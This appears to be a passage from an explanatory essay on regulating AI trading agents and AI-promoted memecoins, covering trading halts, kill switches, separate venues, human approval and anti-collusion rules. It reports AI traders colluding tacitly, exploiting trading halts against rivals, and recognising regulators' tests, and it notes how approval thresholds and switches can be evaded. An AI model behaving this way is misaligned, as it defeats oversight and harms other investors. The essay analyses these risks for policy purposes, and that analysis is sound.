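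Investors' losses have led Congress both to rescue companies and to regulate them more strictly. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue for the banks, and the S&P 500 fell almost 9 per cent. Four days later the House passed a revised version. Added tax cuts won some votes, but the fall in share prices had clearly frightened members. After the telecoms crash, by contrast, the government let WorldCom and Global Crossing go bankrupt. Millions of savers had lost money, and Congress responded in 2002 by passing strict new accounting rules almost unanimously.

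The main difference was that a banking collapse would have stopped ordinary firms from borrowing and paying their staff. WorldCom's network kept running while the company was bankrupt, so its customers lost little, though its shareholders lost nearly everything. If banks and hospitals came to depend on an AI company's models and the company went bankrupt, a court could likewise keep the models running under new owners. The dependence on AI would continue, but the people who had profited from the boom would lose their influence.

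Voters' behaviour in November also counts against the idea that share ownership protects the industry. Many of the people who rejected data centres must have owned shares in AI companies through their pensions. Two days later the Nasdaq 100 fell sharply on fears that the new Congress would slow construction. When that Congress meets in January 2027, its members will know how investors reacted to the prospect of stricter rules, and their votes will give some evidence of how much they care about that reaction.

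## What could interrupt the feedback

Congress may take years to write rules for AI companies. Exchanges, financial regulators and social media firms can act sooner, mostly on how attention drives trading and how trading moves prices. They have much less control over how share prices affect AI spending. So far, nervous investors and local opposition to data centres have done the most to slow that spending.

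### Trading halts

A trading halt temporarily stops orders from moving prices. American exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, pause it again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. Another rule pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far above or below its recent average.

Even a brief trading halt can help. At the worst moment of the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the main S&P 500 contract for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

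A badly designed halt can make selling worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market early after a 7 per cent fall. The limits were so close together that, after the first halt, investors had good reason to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then dropped the rule. Economists call this rush towards a limit the magnet effect. Bad economic news also gave Chinese investors a reason to sell. In March 2020 the American rule, whose limits are further apart, halted trading four times, and an industry review found no significant magnet effect.

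Trading halts have done less to stop booms. The American market-wide rule halts trading only when prices fall. Exchanges paused GameStop nine times on 25 January 2021, yet two days later its closing price was more than four times as high. Many memecoins trade on exchanges that run as software on a blockchain and have no halts.

Brunnermeier adds that AI traders could learn to exploit trading halts. For example, an agent that knew a rival had to sell before the close might push the price to the limit that triggers a halt, so that the rival couldn't sell.

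### A switch for AI agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed AI trading in *Agents of change*, a speech to a European Central Bank forum in June (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She did not propose a design. Seers (2026) reported the speech as a possible change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

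EU rules already require a firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. If staff had stopped the software after five minutes, they would probably have avoided most of the loss, and other firms could have carried on trading.

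Brunnermeier calls a market-wide off switch partly an illusion because it would stop the other firms too. Suppose there are bids for 100 shares at each price, the prices are 5 cents apart, and AI agents are bidding for 80 of every 100 shares. An order to sell 300 shares uses up the bids at three prices, so the last share sells for 10 cents less than the first. With the agents switched off, the same order uses up the bids at 15 prices, and the last share sells for 70 cents less than the first. The switch could also stop an agent after it had bought shares but before it had sold the futures meant to protect it from a fall in their price. Its owner might then have to sell other assets to meet a demand for collateral.

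The strength of this objection depends on which programs the switch stops. Ordinary trading algorithms supply most of the liquidity in big markets, so switching them all off today would be dangerous. A switch that stopped only autonomous AI agents would remove very little liquidity, because so few regulated firms let agents trade autonomously. But exchanges receive orders with no record of the reasoning behind them, so firms would have to label their agents' orders truthfully before a crisis. A firm that feared being switched off would have a reason not to label them truthfully.

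Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

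In 2024, Hall proposed that firms train and test trading AI in simulated markets alongside other agents before using it, according to Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*. He also warned that heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong (Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*). That gives a manager a personal reason to keep a way of shutting off her own firm's agents, though she couldn't shut off those of other firms.

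### Separate markets

Brunnermeier proposes dividing trading between two venues, one for slow, simple orders and the other for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI venue fails, the regulator can switch it off and let essential trades move to the slow one. People who trade on the slow venue every day also keep their skills. The split lowers liquidity in normal times, because buyers in one venue may miss sellers in the other.

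Some evidence suggests that human traders are still useful. In 2020, the New York Stock Exchange closed its trading floor for two months because of Covid and ran entirely on electronic trading. Jonathan Brogaard, Matthew Ringgenberg and Dominik Roesch found that trading costs, volatility and pricing errors rose for the affected shares, most of all around the opening and closing auctions. But the floor traders had been working alongside programs, and nobody has tested whether they could replace those programs in a crash.

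Keeping AI out of the slow venue would be hard, because a person can type in whatever an AI model recommends. It might be even harder to keep customers there, since IEX, an American exchange that delays every order by 350 millionths of a second to reduce the advantage of speed, has been an exchange since 2016 but handles only a few per cent of share trading. A slower and less liquid venue might need a subsidy, or a rule that sends some orders there, to be ready when needed.

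### Human approval and hard limits

Another way to limit an agent's price impact is to make a person approve its large orders. But if the threshold is too high, orders that move prices go through without review, and if it is too low, people approve everything without looking. Brunnermeier's more fundamental objection is that a person who cannot understand a trade cannot judge it, so requiring approval would let regulators blame someone but would not put anyone in control of the agent.

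Agents could place too many orders for a person to review properly. A supervisor working an eight-hour day can spend eight minutes on each of 60 orders, but only 48 seconds on each of 600. Breeden thinks human approval of every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". If approval were required only for orders above $1 million, an agent could avoid it by sending ten orders of $900,000, so the rule would have to count the agent's total trading over a day or a week.

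A mistake at Citigroup's London office in May 2022 tested both automatic limits and human approval. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. For the rest, the system showed him 711 warnings in a window that he could dismiss without scrolling through them, and he did. An algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. The automatic limits worked without anyone understanding the trade, so they avoid Brunnermeier's objection. But they can't distinguish a mistake from a sensible large order, and they don't restrict the combined trading of a thousand agents that each stay within their limits.

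### Making collusion harder to sustain

In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short time and then fills them all at a single price. Brunnermeier suggests frequent batch auctions, random closing times and less detailed public data to stop algorithms from enforcing restraint on each other.

The idea is to delay punishment. In the earlier two-trader example, each earns 18 when both hold back, 20 by secretly overtrading, and 16 when both trade aggressively. Suppose that whenever cheating is discovered, both trade aggressively for two rounds, which costs the cheat 4 in total. If the rival notices after one round, the cheat has gained only 2. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, the cheat has gained 6, so cheating pays and the restraint should break down.

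Batching alone might not achieve this. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's algorithms learned to collude by punishing each other in a simulated market that already filled all of a period's orders at one price. Hiding past prices ended that collusion, but a public market can't hide its prices for long. Longer batches would mix in more random orders, which should make cheating harder to spot, but noise also made the algorithms mistakenly cautious, which kept their profits up.

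The evidence is firmer that batch auctions would solve a different problem, in which fast traders race to act on the same price change before others can withdraw their offers. Using messages from the London Stock Exchange, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill estimated that ending these races would cut investors' cost of liquidity by 17 per cent.

Brunnermeier also suggests judging collusion by its outcome. Algorithms that never communicate leave a court no messages to read and no intent to prove, so the law could make firms show that their profits came from fair competition. EU market-abuse law already partly does this by banning trades that are likely to give misleading signals or set an artificial price, regardless of intent. But it is unclear whether that ban would cover algorithms that merely trade less than competing algorithms would.

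A court would also have to know how much profit a firm would earn under competition. Suppose that profit would average 100 a year and typically vary by 50 from year to year. If collusion raised the average to 110, about the effect in the main low-noise simulation, a court would need about 100 years of accounts to distinguish the increase from luck by the usual statistical standard. Honest firms that had a few good years could easily be accused of collusion.

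Testing the software would be more practical. A regulator could put a firm's algorithm into a simulated market, as Hall suggested, then force a rival to overtrade and see whether the algorithm retaliates. This could catch a Q-learning program, but a language model might recognise the test, as several recognised the Hommes experiment.

### Labels, bots and paid promotion

Regulators can also try to weaken the link between AI posts and human buyers. Several current rules affect AI agents that promote memecoins, but each leaves a large gap.

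| Rule | In force since | What it does | Effect on a memecoin bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | August 2026 | Makes AI systems disclose what they are, and requires labels on some published AI text | No text label needed if a person reviews the posts and takes editorial responsibility |
| EU crypto regulation (MiCA), market-abuse rules | December 2024 | Bans profiting from praise of a token you secretly hold | Applies once the token trades, or has applied to trade, on a regulated platform |
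| California's bot law | July 2019 | Bans bots that hide what they are in order to sell something | None if the bot is open about being a bot |
| US Securities Act, section 17(b) | 1933 | Makes paid promoters of a security disclose the payment | Usually none, because most memecoins are not treated as securities |
| US Federal Trade Commission rule on fake reviews | October 2024 | Bans the trade in fake followers and views | Covers a bought audience but not the posts |

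People followed Truth Terminal because it was an AI, so labeling it as one would not have stopped it. Labels may not do much in less unusual cases either. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments for various policies, telling some that an AI had written them, some that a human expert had, and others nothing. The arguments were about equally persuasive in all three groups. The study did not test share tips, and people might be warier when their own money is at stake. Hidden marks in AI text tend to disappear when someone rewrites it, and a promoter can use an open model that adds none.

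Platforms can act much faster than courts. In January 2026 X cut off apps that rewarded people for posting, often with crypto tokens, because the apps had filled the site with AI-written replies. Kaito, the best-known of these services, closed its rewards programme, and its token's price fell sharply. X had stopped these apps from rewarding AI posts with tokens within a day, without a new law.

But platforms choose which accounts to suspend for their own reasons. In June 2025 X suspended the accounts of Pump.fun and of Eliza Labs, the company behind ElizaOS. Eliza Labs sued, alleging that X had demanded expensive licence fees and copied its products. Whether or not that is true, X's owner also builds AI, so it has a commercial interest in deciding whose agents can reach the public.

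Regulators enforce rules on paid promotion slowly. In June 2021 Kim Kardashian promoted a crypto token called EthereumMax without disclosing that she had been paid $250,000. The Securities and Exchange Commission treated the token as a security, and she agreed to pay $1.26 million in October 2022, almost 16 months after her post. A penalty this late might deter the next promoter, but it can't interrupt a boom that moves as fast as GOAT's.

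A securities case would be harder to bring against a typical memecoin promoter now, because staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities. Other fraud laws still apply to them. In 2021, for example, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission used commodities law to accuse the software entrepreneur John McAfee of buying obscure tokens, praising them on Twitter and selling to his followers.

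In 2024 the FBI created its own AI-themed token, NexFundAI, and waited for firms to offer to fake trading in it. Prosecutors charged several firms and people with using bots to make tokens look popular.

Neither American nor EU law treats an AI agent as a person who can be fined, so responsibility falls on whoever runs it or profits from it. This works when a bot's known operator secretly owns the token. It works badly in cases like GOAT, where responsibility is spread among the token's anonymous creator, the operator of a bot whose assets were held openly, and thousands of other promoters. Much of what they posted was a joke rather than a false claim.

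### What supervisors cannot see

A regulator can't choose sensibly between these brakes without knowing what AI agents do in markets. The Bank of England told MPs in April that it was testing whether AI agents herd, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Its main experiment is Project Logos, which it runs with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The project puts language-model agents into a simulated market to find out which features of their design lead to herding.

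Breeden says this work can also test remedies, such as adding public policy aims to an agent's goals. Such experiments are much cheaper than trying a rule on a real market. But their results may not apply in other settings, since small changes to the model or its instructions altered the outcome in the bubble and herding experiments. Logos would be most informative if trading firms supplied the instructions and risk limits they actually use, but they have commercial reasons to keep these secret.

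The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, began consulting in June 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI. It has no power to enforce them, so they matter only if national regulators write them into their own rules or check firms against them. Common standards would still help, because a strict rule in London does little if the same AI agents can trade from elsewhere.

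Financial firms often know little about the AI they use. In the British survey of financial firms, outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms said that they understood these systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to 凤凰网. If a supervisor asks a bank how its trading model will behave in a crash, the bank may therefore only be able to repeat what the supplier has told it.

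Regulators can question some suppliers directly. In November 2025 EU authorities designated 19 technology companies as critical to finance and began overseeing them. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

Trading records have a similar gap. EU firms must report whether a person or an algorithm made each investment decision, but not which AI model the algorithm uses or what instructions it has. Supervisors also lack figures for how much money autonomous agents control and how often people overrule them. The agents' risk rules may be the most useful missing data, since varying those rules limited market-wide selling far more than adding AI suppliers did in Kohli's simulation.

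Promotion schemes are hard to prove because different organisations hold different parts of the evidence. A social media company can see which accounts post together, an exchange has records of who traded, and the wallets on a blockchain are public but anonymous. An investigator has to match all three to show that the person running a thousand bots to promote a token also sold it.

### The case against new rules

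Most of the danger from AI agents in regulated markets is still hypothetical, while restrictions on automated trading have real costs. In April 2012, Canadian regulators began charging trading firms according to how many messages they sent, including orders and cancellations. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that fast traders cut back and the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 9 per cent, which made trading more expensive for people. Separate markets or a limit on AI agents could do the same on a larger scale.

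AI may also make some markets steadier. A Bank of England paper suggested that better risk management and more personalized investment strategies could reduce herding, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading*. In Kohli's simulation, however, more personalized advice slightly increased the worst market-wide selling. Better risk management could still help if firms did not all set their limits at the same level.

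Cheap financial advice is probably the largest benefit at stake. Only about 9 per cent of British adults paid for regulated advice in the year before the Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey. For a saver with £10,000, a human adviser who charges £1,000 a year would take a tenth of her money, while an AI service might charge £50. A new rule requiring a person to spend 15 minutes checking each of the service's monthly recommendations, at £100 an hour, would add £300 a year to the cost. The saver would then probably go without advice or ask a general chatbot that no financial regulator supervises.

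Breeden argues for acting early because the technology keeps surprising regulators, who might have little time to write rules once agents were trading on a large scale. Requiring firms to report what their agents do would cost much less than restricting them, and the reports could show whether stricter rules were worth the cost. Separate markets are harder to postpone because they depend on experienced human traders, who may be scarce by the time a regulator decides to open one.
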